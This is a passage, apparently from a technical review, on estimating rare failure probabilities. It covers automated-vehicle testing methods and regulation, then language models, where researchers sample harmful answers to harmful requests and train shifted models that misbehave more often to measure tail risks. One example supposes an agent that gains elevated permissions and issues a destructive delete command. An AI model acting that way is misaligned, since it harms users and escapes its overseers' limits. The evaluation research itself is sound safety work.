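The bound loosens as the number of parameters grows, because the first batch of tests explores less of the boundary. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, measured this in two experiments. In one, a car cut in ahead of the automated car while another followed closely behind. In the other, random noise in every pixel of a traffic sign image could cause a classifier to misread the sign.

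| Method | Cut-in with a close follower | Traffic sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | 5.3 times the reference value | 14.3 times |
| The same, with the first tests collected in several batches | 2.5 times | 9.5 times |
| Ordinary estimate, without the enlarged region | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

These ratios are rough. For the cut-in, the reference value comes from a million plain runs with only about 20 crashes, and the probabilities in the paper's text imply a ratio of about 3.3 for the version with several batches. The last row has no guarantee against missed regions, although it looks best. For the traffic signs, the researchers stopped the search for dominating points after 72 hours, when it had found 100 and many more remained. Without the remaining points, the certificate no longer applies to the upper bound either.

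An upper bound 14 times too high may still show that a system meets a target. It is less useful for comparing two systems with similar risks, as the 2022 paper acknowledges.

### When a harder test does not clear an easier one

In the cut-in example, a shorter gap and a slower car ahead make a scenario more extreme. Region A fits the monotonicity assumption because it lies at the extreme corner of the space. Region B violates the assumption because the car under test does not fail when a car 9 m/s slower cuts in with a gap of 35 m, which is more extreme than any scenario in B.

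The car passes some scenarios that are more extreme than any in region B. These fill 1 percent of the space, so about ten of 1,000 uniform tests would fall among them. After even one such pass, the testers would count all of B as safe, because they assume that a car that passes a scenario also passes every milder one. The supposed upper bound would then leave out 98 percent of the failure probability. The testers would find out that this assumption is wrong only if a test landed in B, where the car would fail a milder scenario than one it had passed.

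Real systems often behave like this, including five of the eight that Li and colleagues tested. For the simple car-following model, the longer Deep-PrAE paper plots two-dimensional slices through five of the 15 parameters, and the crash region looks monotone in every slice. That is reasonable evidence of monotonicity for a car that crashes mainly because its braking is limited, but the crash region may not be monotone when the cause is a fault in tracking or planning software. Arief and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee for systems that violate the assumption.

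### Sorting the space into safe, failing and undecided parts

Part-X, from Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, doesn't assume that harder scenarios are more likely to fail. It needs a safety metric that is positive when the system passes and negative when it fails, and a system that always behaves the same way in the same scenario. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split each undecided part of the scenario space in two. At the start, the whole space is undecided.
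2. Run some tests spread across each new part, then more where a failure looks most likely.
3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each part and calculate a plausible range for the metric at every point.
4. Label the part "satisfying" if the whole range is above zero everywhere in it, and "violating" if the range is below zero everywhere. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
5. Keep running a few tests in labelled parts, mostly where the model gives failure a higher probability. If the new results cast doubt on a label, return that part to the undecided group.

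The search ends when it runs out of tests or when every part has a label or is too small to split. Separate models can represent jumps in the metric between parts of the space, which a single smooth surrogate would represent poorly.

Part-X can estimate the failing volume in two ways. The conservative estimate adds the volume of the undecided parts to that of the violating parts. On three mathematical functions with two parameters each, this estimate was 1.2, 1.9 and 3.9 times the volume that random sampling found. The other estimate uses the Gaussian processes to predict failures inside every part, and it was within 4 percent of the random sampling result on all three functions.

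Pedrielli and colleagues also tested a simulated F-16 with a system that automatically avoids hitting the ground. They varied the aircraft's starting roll, pitch and yaw, and repeated the search 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 tests per search. As the starting altitude increases, the failure region shrinks and eventually disappears.

| Starting altitude | Searches that found a crash, out of 50 | Failing share estimated by Part-X, per million | Upper limit, per million | Uniform sampling, per million |
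|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 687 | 702 | 679 |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0 |

If 2.3 in a million scenarios fail, 5,000 uniform tests have about a 1 percent chance of hitting a failure. Part-X found one in 70 percent of its searches at that altitude. At 2,338.4 feet, 46 of 50 searches found no crash, although crashes were possible. An ordinary search for failures would have produced no findings in those 46 cases, but Part-X still estimated that a small share of scenarios fail, and the regions it had left undecided showed where to test next. Its estimates were too high near the point where failures disappear, which is safer than being too low.

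The upper limits are much lower than plain testing could justify. After 5,000 uniform tests without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 600 per million. The difference comes from trusting the Gaussian processes. The published limits reflect the spread among the 50 repeated searches, so they don't account for an error that all 50 share.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the volume that the algorithm misclassifies, and each bound holds with a stated probability. The proofs assume that the metric is smooth within each part of the space and that the Gaussian processes have the right settings, but in practice the program has to estimate some of them from the tests.

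Region B could violate the smoothness assumption. If the metric stays well above zero until the tracking fault appears, a Gaussian process fitted to the surrounding tests would predict that B is safe. Part-X would then label the area around B "satisfying" and run few further tests there. But if the metric falls gradually towards B, Part-X would probably leave the area undecided and test it more closely.

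To get a failure probability from this map, testers would have to add up the exposure of all violating and undecided parts. The total is an upper bound on the failure probability if every part labelled "satisfying" is safe.

Part-X can also assess tests chosen by another program. It then classifies the space from the existing results without adding tests. Parts with too few tests to fit a model stay unclassified, which shows the testers which areas the other program barely tested.

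### Practical checks

None of the following checks proves that a search was complete, but each can expose some missed regions at little cost.

One is to see whether a few weights dominate the estimate. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which equals the number of runs if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. Consider the failing runs among 1,000 uniform cut-ins. If one of them is in region B and 40 are in A, the effective sample size is 1.04, a clear sign that the estimate depends on a single run. If B was missed, all 40 weights are equal and the effective sample size is 40, the best possible value. The check can detect a region that the tests have barely touched, but not one they have never entered.

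*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) makes a similar criticism, that the measure cannot assess how diverse the samples are or detect an estimator with infinite variance. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) offers a more refined check and stabilises the largest weights, but it too relies on the observed weights.

Repeating the whole search from different random seeds can reveal failure regions that a single search missed. If ten teams each ran 1,000 uniform tests, about four would report one failure per million cut-ins and the others around 50 or more. The disagreement would show that some of the estimates were wrong. In the F-16 experiment at 2,338.0 feet, three searches would have a 97 percent chance of finding a crash at least once. At 2,338.4 feet, where only 8 percent of searches succeeded, it would take 36 searches to have a 95 percent chance.

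Agreement between repeated searches is weaker evidence, because they can all miss the same region. Region A is 40 times as large as B, so a search that stays with the first failure it finds would settle in A 40 times out of 41. Twenty such searches would all end in A 61 percent of the time. Restarting only the part of the program that picks the next test helps even less, because every restart uses the same surrogate. In Yeh's experiments on systems with several failure regions, one such method left a region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs.

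Testers can also reserve some runs for scenarios drawn from the exposure distribution. This is the only check here that gives an upper bound on the total probability of all missed regions without assuming anything about their shape or position. If n such runs produce no failures outside the known regions, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/n. This bound is loose, because after 3,000 such runs it is still 1,000 per million cut-ins, 20 times the exposure of region B. Its accuracy also depends on that of the exposure distribution.

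As a related precaution for surrogate methods, Yeh recommends choosing new tests from a large random sample of the exposure distribution instead of letting an optimiser pick any point in the space. But 13 of the 17 underestimates that the stopping rule accepted came from searches that took this precaution, so Yeh also recommends checking coverage whatever the method.

Finally, testers can plant a failure region by changing the simulator to report a failure whenever the gap and speed fall within a chosen box. They then run a search without giving it the box's location and check whether it finds the region. A search with 1,000 uniform tests would have a 63 percent chance of finding a planted region the size of B. If a method finds 20 out of 20 randomly planted regions, one per search, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of missing another region of the same kind is 14 percent.

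Researchers use test problems with known failure regions in the same way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes one with three failure regions. As failures become rarer, the boundary near the third region changes abruptly, and adaptive methods easily overlook that region. The paper's method uses a heavy-tailed proposal distribution, so it needs fewer iterations to reach distant failures. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, two competing methods gave biased estimates, and the bias grew as failures became rarer or the number of samples fell.

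Finding planted failure regions suggests only that a method can find real faults that are similarly hard to find. A method that finds a large planted region may miss small ones, and a method that can follow a gradual decline in the safety metric may miss a fault that appears without warning. Testers should therefore vary the size and position of the planted regions, and include some where the metric stays at safe levels until the system fails.

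## Deciding from the results: repair, comparison and approval

Engineers who have mapped regions A and B must decide which fault to repair first, and later whether the repaired version is safer than the old one. An approval authority must decide whether the car may drive on public roads. The tests must provide different information for each decision.

### Repair

Repair naturally starts from a map of failure regions, but the map shows only the regions that tests have hit. The choice of tests therefore affects how safe the repaired car will be. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software engineering to calculate this effect.

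In the simplest version, the car has a single failure region, and a scenario drawn from real driving falls in it with probability q. If any test lands in the region, engineers fix the fault and the failure probability drops to zero. Otherwise it stays at q. After t tests drawn from the exposure distribution, the expected remaining failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

Testers can instead spread their tests over n types of scenario, such as cut-ins and pedestrian crossings, and run tᵢ tests of type i. If each of those tests reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected remaining failure probability is

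q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

Some faults, such as a general weakness in perception, can appear in every type of scenario. If every test has the same chance d of revealing the fault, spreading the tests results in the safer car only when d is greater than q.

Other faults affect a single type of scenario. Running equally many tests of each of the n types is better than drawing tests from traffic if the affected type makes up less than about 1/n of real scenarios, because that type then gets more tests than traffic would give it. If the type is more common than that, drawing tests from traffic is better.

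Suppose there are ten scenario types, the testers can run 10,000 tests, and a fault that affects only cut-ins causes a failure in one of every 10,000 real scenarios.

| Cut-ins as a share of real scenarios | Chance that a cut-in test reveals the fault | Remaining failures per 100,000 scenarios, tests drawn from traffic | Remaining failures, 1,000 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.7 | less than 0.001 |
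| 10% | 0.1% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 3.7 | 8.2 |

When a car has several failure regions, the failure rate expected to remain after repairs is the sum of the rates expected to remain from each region. The example car fails in 51 of every million cut-ins. If engineers fix every region that the tests hit, 1,000 evenly spread tests leave an average of 18 failures per million, while 1,000 tests drawn from traffic leave 49. Adding region C, which is tiny but common in traffic, raises the car's initial rate to 1,051 failures per million. Evenly spread tests then leave an average of 923, and tests drawn from traffic leave 416. Testers who don't know which kind of region the car has therefore have good reason to run some tests of each kind.

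The model assumes that every fix removes a whole region and creates no new one. Real repairs can leave part of a region in place or cause new failures. After retraining, for example, Bulat and colleagues' warehouse robot no longer stopped at gaps that were too narrow. After a repair, engineers can rerun the tests on both sides of the old boundary to see whether the region has disappeared or only shrunk.

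Zhao and colleagues also warn that fixing more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. They cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand of those. A search for danger that ignores exposure can fill a repair list with such rare faults, as a search that settled in region A would.

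Engineers therefore need at least a rough estimate of exposure for each region on the map to prioritize repairs. They also need to judge rarity across the whole fleet. A fault that one car would meet once in 5,000 years of driving would occur about once a year in a fleet of 5,000 cars in constant use, which may be too often if it kills someone.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose an update removes region B but introduces region D, which contains five of every million cut-ins. The failure probability falls from 51 to 6 per million, so the new version is much safer overall, but the total does not show that the update created a fault. If the company expands to a city where the cut-ins in D are ten times as common, the new version will fail in 51 of every million cut-ins there, 50 of them in scenarios that the old version handled. The crashes in D could also be more severe than those in B, which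 a probability that counts all failures equally would not show.

A map would reveal region D, but comparing versions only by the size of their failure regions can also mislead, because a version with smaller regions can still fail more often in traffic. Testers deciding whether to replace one version with another therefore need the failure probability to judge the overall change and the map to look for new faults.

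Small improvements are hard to measure from separate estimates. If an update removes a tenth of region B, the failure probability falls from 51 to 46 per million. If the two probabilities are estimated independently, each with a relative standard error of 10 percent, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 7 per million, which is larger than the improvement of 5 per million.

Running both versions in the same scenarios gives a much more precise answer for the same number of runs, because scenarios where both have the same outcome cancel out. Of the 284 tests in the earlier calculation, a quarter, or about 71, are drawn from region B, and about seven of those fall in the repaired part. The estimated difference is still 5 per million, but its standard error falls to about 1.9 per million. An error in the estimated exposure of B also affects both versions alike, so it cannot reverse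 the ranking here.

Engineers can see what the update changed from the runs in which the old and new versions disagree. A single scenario that the old version passed and the new one fails is enough reason to look for a new failure region. Running both versions on the same scenarios helps less if the system's behavior varies between runs of the same scenario, because the versions can then disagree by chance.

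### What approval rules require

Wu and colleagues note that ISO 34502 uses the pass rate. An authority can learn little from a pass rate unless the rules also specify how testers choose the scenarios.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, instead divides cut-ins into those in which a competent and careful driver could prevent a collision and those in which no such driver could. The system has to avoid a collision in all the preventable ones. For a slower car that has been visibly moving over for long enough, the dividing line is a time to collision, measured as that car enters the lane. The system must avoid it if this time is longer than

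v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the speed difference. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs to shed the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before it brakes.

When the other car is 7.5 m/s slower, the line is at a time to collision of 0.98 seconds, or a gap of about 7 m. The cut-ins in region B begin with a gap of about 41 m. Even if the other car took a second to reach the lane, the gap would be 34 m and the time to collision 4.5 seconds. Every failure in B would therefore be a preventable collision, and the car under test would break the rule however rarely such cut-ins occurred in traffic. The rule is an areas-based requirement because it allows no failure region to extend into the preventable part of the scenario space.

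Where the line falls depends on the driver model. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's simulations, the model based on a clause of the regulation avoided at least 189 collisions that the model of a careful and competent human did not.

A broader regulation is close to taking effect. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the two parallel versions of the rules. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it under a 1958 agreement, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

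Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

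The January 2026 draft of the global version, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, requires a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". It also says the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, written after the vote, confirms that the adopted framework includes the comparison with a human driver.

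Manufacturers must demonstrate this with a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Authorities check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions and whether its simulations are credible. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, similarly require manufacturers to document the absence of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

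None of this sets a maximum failure probability. According to a March 2026 session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley notes that the draft contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

The comparison with a human driver can therefore mean different things. Suppose careful human drivers would crash in 60 of every million cut-ins, all of them extremely close. The example car fails in 51, so it is safer on average, but 50 of its failures are in mild cut-ins that those drivers would handle easily. The car meets the standard if the authority compares failure probabilities, but falls short if it compares performance scenario by scenario, as Regulation 157 does for cut-ins. The sentence about not causing collisions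 suggests the stricter reading, at least where the car is at fault.

The Alliance objects that the draft does not define the human baseline or say how a manufacturer would show that it has met that baseline. It also says the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so it is unclear when testing is complete. It calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable and would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk. The complaint about the baseline is fair, since two authorities could reach opposite decisions from the same results. A fixed list of tests would remove that ambiguity, but manufacturers could then tune their software to the list.

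Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* favors no single approach to the human comparison. It leaves the choice to manufacturers, who are to explain how they determine and apply the comparison. The details are still being worked out. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provisions.

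US law makes a direct copy unlikely because federal vehicle standards must be objective and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked the public about possible conflicts with existing US standards. In July, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the agency will accept comments until July 2027.

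### An independent test before deployment

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed an assessment that a third party could carry out before a vehicle is deployed on a large scale. The assessors treat the vehicle as a black box and give it two tests, one for basic skills and one for its crash rate in traffic.

The *Behavioral Competency Test* resembles a driving-licence test. For each type of scenario, the assessors sort the possible tests into five levels of risk, which for cut-ins depend on the braking required. They skip the trivial and infeasible levels and sample the rest more densely where the risk is higher. The vehicle must avoid a collision in every sampled test to be certified for that skill.

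The certificate comes with a stated level of confidence. This confidence depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones. Each passed test therefore vouches for a neighbourhood around it with radius

γ = 1/δ,

where δ is the risk assigned to the test. A passed low-risk test covers a large neighbourhood and a passed high-risk test a small one. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues set the probability that a passed test has no hidden failure around it to 1. The tests don't measure that probability, so the stated confidence is only as good as the assumption.

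The assessors could easily miss region B. Ignoring reaction time, a car needs to brake at v²/(2 × gap) to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. For a typical cut-in in B, this is only about 0.7 m/s², which is gentle braking, so B would lie at the low-risk level, where tests are sparse, or at the trivial level, where there are none. The most dangerous corner of region A requires 3.75 m/s², so the assessors would test there more densely.

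Besides whether the car passed, the assessors record how close it came to a collision and whether it reacted too weakly or too strongly. A more cautious car does not automatically do better, because braking harder than necessary can cause the car behind to crash into it.

The *Driving Intelligence Test* estimates the crash rate by importance sampling in simulated traffic. At each moment, the program calculates a criticality for every nearby vehicle:

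criticality = Σ (probability of a manoeuvre) × (chance that the manoeuvre causes a crash),

where the sum covers all the manoeuvres that the vehicle could make next. The program makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest criticality, lets all the others drive normally, and weights the outcome to correct for the change.

The chance of a crash in this formula comes from a human-driver model that stands in for the car under test. A human would easily handle the cut-ins in region B, so their criticality would be close to zero and the program would hardly make them more frequent. The estimated crash rate would still be unbiased, but measuring B's share of it would take about as many simulated cut-ins as plain sampling.

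The two tests can give very different impressions of the same vehicle. In the companion paper, Autoware had no collisions in the cut-in tests but crashed about once every 330 miles in simulated journeys. An authority would need both results, because the cut-in result shows too little about the overall risk and the crash rate shows too little about which skills the vehicle lacks.

Liu and colleagues also argue against testing only extreme cases. They cite a finding that over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testers who concentrated on extreme conditions would therefore miss the circumstances of most crashes. The figure does not show that ordinary conditions are especially risky, because most driving happens in them too.

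### Does the simulated result hold on the road?

A precise failure probability from a simulator can still be wrong for the real car. Zhao and colleagues propose a check called *risk estimation fidelity*, which compares the failure probability estimated in simulation, p̂ₛ, with the one estimated on the road, p̂ᵣ. The simulator passes if

P(|p̂ₛ − p̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest difference the testers will tolerate and 1 − α is the required confidence.

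In the paper's invented example, near misses count as failures. The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25 percent. The simulated rate is 1.15 percentage points lower. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 points, and treating the difference as normally distributed around the observed value, the probability of staying within the tolerance is about 83 percent. The simulator fails, because the testers required 95 percent. They then run more simulations, and finally improve the simulator:

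| Simulation | Near misses | Rate | Probability that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

More simulated runs reduce the simulation's sampling error, but they don't remove the simulator's bias or the road data's sampling error. With only 500 road scenarios, the road estimate has a standard error of 0.81 points, so even with unlimited simulated runs, the simulated and road rates would have to be within about 0.7 points of each other for the simulator to pass.

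Once the improved simulator has passed, the testers run it 50,000 times and observe 1,415 near misses. The 95 percent confidence interval for the simulated car's near-miss rate is 2.69 to 2.98 percent, while the road data alone give an interval of about 1.8 to 5.0 percent for the real rate. The large simulation has not narrowed the uncertainty about the real rate unless there is separate evidence that the simulator matches real operation, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also generous, since it is more than half of the measured road rate.

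The check is much weaker when failures are rare. The example car fails in 5.1 of every 100,000 cut-ins, so it would pass all 500 cut-ins on the road 97.5 percent of the time. The estimated road failure rate would then be zero, and so would its variance by the formula above. A simulator that lacked the tracking fault that causes region B would most likely produce no failures in 2,000 cut-ins drawn from traffic. Both estimates and their estimated variances would then be zero, so the simulator would pass at any tolerance and confidence level. Yet by the 3/n rule, 500 passes on the road only show that the real failure probability is below 0.6 percent, which is more than a hundred times its true value.

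Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They regard a failed check as good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unrepresentative, but not a pass as proof of accuracy. To prove accuracy, testers would also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how its developers built it. Zhao and colleagues leave combining such evidence with test results in a Bayesian argument to future work.

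Two estimates can also agree even when they come from completely different failures. The check weighs both kinds of error equally, although a simulator that misses a real hazard is far more dangerous than one that produces a false one.

With a map, testers can check the simulator more directly by taking a few scenarios from each failure region, and a few from just outside it, to a test track. If the simulator is right about region B, the real car should fail in every cut-in inside the region and pass those just outside. A handful of runs could confirm that, whereas counting failures in ordinary traffic would take many thousands. Track tests inside the mapped regions can't reveal failure regions that are missing from the simulator, so testers also need to try scenarios that the simulator classifies as safe.

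### What robotaxi fleets can confirm

Deployed fleets drive far more miles on the road than any test programme. Waymo had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The following table shows what can be concluded from that distance if the fleet has a fifth of the human rate, roughly the ratio that Waymo reports for injury crashes. The last column gives the chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95 percent confidence.

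| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected with human drivers | Expected for the fleet | Chance of demonstrating an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash, Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 | 1,023 | 205 | almost certain |
| Outcome ten times rarer | 0.377 | 102 | 20 | almost certain |
| Outcome a hundred times rarer | 0.0377 | 10 | 2 | 94% |
| Death, 2025 national average | 0.011 | 3 | 0.6 | none |

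Waymo's reported rate corresponds to about 180 injury crashes. A count of that size has a sampling error of about 7 percent, so chance cannot explain the gap between Waymo's rate and the human benchmark. Any remaining doubt is about the benchmark, such as whether it covers the same kinds of road and whether minor injuries were reported in the same way.

The record can also support conclusions about more serious crashes, down to outcomes that human drivers cause about once in 27 million miles. It can't yet support conclusions about deaths, so for those an authority has to rely on simulation, or on an argument that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths.

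Fleet data can also expose some failure regions. Cars in the Safety Pilot programme recorded about one cut-in every 84 miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have encountered about 3.2 million. A failure region like B would have caused about 160 failures by now, and one like A about three. A region with a tenth of A's exposure would probably have caused none. Fleet driving exposes the common faults without anyone having to guess where they are, but passengers and other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

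Each new software release starts with no driving record. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the company would need to drive the new version about 12 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with 95 percent confidence. An authority that wants to detect such a change before release has to compare the two versions in simulation.

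Crash counts also leave out what happens after the first impact. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged them about 20 feet. A simulation that stops at the first collision would record one failure and miss the dragging. The draft global regulation would require the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise.

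Near misses give earlier warning because they are more common. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of simple warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a dataset of human driving. In comparisons between a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly ranked the crash as more dangerous 88 percent of the time, and time to collision 83 percent.

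Such measures can show that a fleet's driving has become riskier after an update. Converting near misses into an expected number of deaths is much less reliable, because the ratio of near misses to crashes differs between systems, as it did between the driver models of de Gelder and Op den Camp.

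## Language models: rare failures without a parameter space

A tester can shorten the gap in a cut-in by 10 percent, but has no equivalent way to adjust a prompt, the text a user gives a language model. Testers could in principle still define a volume by counting texts. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, builds text from 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody would type, so the share that causes a failure would be almost useless as a measure of the model's safety.

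The exposure distribution for a language model is whatever users type, including the tasks they give to agents (language models that act on a computer through tools). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once per million messages would happen over 2,500 times a day.

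Chance also enters in a second place. A language model usually picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. If v(x) is the chance of failure for prompt x, and f(x) is that prompt's share of all prompts, then

p = Σ f(x) v(x).

This is the earlier formula for the failure probability with a sum in place of the integral, so points-based estimation carries over.

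### The chance of failure for one prompt

One answer per prompt reveals little about v(x). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when 10,000 answers per request were randomly sampled. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

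Importance sampling avoided the need to draw 10,000 answers each time. The proposal distribution was a shifted version of the model that misbehaves more often. This method estimated misbehavior rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, a tenth to a twentieth of the number plain sampling needed.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, from September 2026, applies the same principle to much rarer outputs. It estimates the probability that a model's response to a fixed prompt has a chosen property. The shifted model is a copy of the original, trained to give responses with that property more often while otherwise staying close to it. The researchers tested 319 cases on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The rarest had probabilities of about one in a billion.

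The properties, such as whether a given word appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens, stood in for real failures. The researchers chose them because their true probabilities could be calculated. In ordinary runs, the researchers added up the model's probability of producing the word at each step until it appeared. Every run therefore contributed to the reference value, even if the word never appeared. The error in that value was about 1 percent for the rarest words.

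They required 95 percent of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. By the 3/n rule, plain sampling needs about 3/p runs to meet this requirement. The table gives averages for words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

| Model and length of output | Plain sampling | Shifted model, after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million outputs | 349 outputs |
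| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million outputs | 1,103 outputs |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million outputs | 1,445 outputs |

Training takes another 38,400 outputs for each property. With all computing included, the method was about 1,750 times as efficient as plain sampling on GPT-2 for 10-token outputs and about 950 times as efficient for 50-token outputs. For common events, training uses more computing than it saves. The method used about 146 times as much computing as plain sampling to estimate how often three common words all appear, which happened in 0.66 percent of outputs.

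A factor of ten is a loose standard compared with the 10 percent error in the driving examples, and the method reduced the number of samples needed by less as the researchers tightened that standard. But they had good reason to measure error as a factor, because mean squared relative error can make a method that nearly always underestimates appear accurate. Under that measure, an estimate of zero has an error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. For one word with a probability of about one in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet the method showed its largest improvement over plain sampling in mean squared relative error.

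### When the shifted model neglects part of the event

A word can appear at many positions and after many beginnings. If the shifted model learns only a few of these ways to produce the word, most samples contain none of the others and the estimate is too low, as it is for the car when no test lands in region B.

The September study limits this with a penalty for departing from the original model. The shifted model settled on a few routes and gave estimates that were far too low when the penalty was too weak, while the event stayed too rare to measure when it was too strong. The program therefore adjusts the penalty during training based on the effective sample size, although the researchers acknowledge that this cannot guarantee the sample covers every route.

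The training signal can also leave out part of the event. Suppose the failure is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards every delete command wastes some samples, but the final check discards the false hits. A signal that rewards only some of the ways to fail is worse, because the penalty cannot recover the failures that the signal omits.

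Liu, Didier and colleagues measured a related error using a small story-writing model that continued a prompt and a classifier that scored each continuation for toxicity. They first used two methods based on shifted models to draw samples aimed at the most toxic continuations. They then widened the definition of failure to include milder toxicity and reused the same samples to estimate how often it occurred. Both methods gave about 12 cases per 100,000, while the reference value was 29. The result comes from one prompt, and neither method was the September one.

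Their own method is a form of splitting that samples only from the original model. It pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to lead to the event, and continues a similar number from each group, with weights that preserve each group's total probability. The versions that grouped early text by the model's internal state gave estimates within about 2 percent of the reference after the definition changed. But on another prompt, where the event had a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

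All of this is harder with agents because their runs are long, and a run's weight is a product over all its tokens. If each token multiplied the mean square of the weights by 1.1, the mean square would grow about 117-fold over 50 tokens, the length of the longest outputs in the September study, and about 10⁴¹-fold over 1,000. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations, but it requires a model of how users reply, and their experiments cover only single answers.

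### From test prompts to a deployment

In early work, only the prompt was random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models of one to four layers that always output the most likely next token. They drew prompts at random from simple distributions, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a particular rare token would come next. They calculated the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, from 4.3 billion prompts, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model runs.

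Importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the target token, was the most accurate method. The main alternative was to record the model's internal values in ordinary runs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combine every first part with every second part. This yields about 4.3 billion artificial records from 65,000 real ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

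Wu and Hilton remained interested in such methods because they do not have to find a failing prompt. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone could estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero. Treating uncorrelated parts as independent also causes errors, mainly overestimates.

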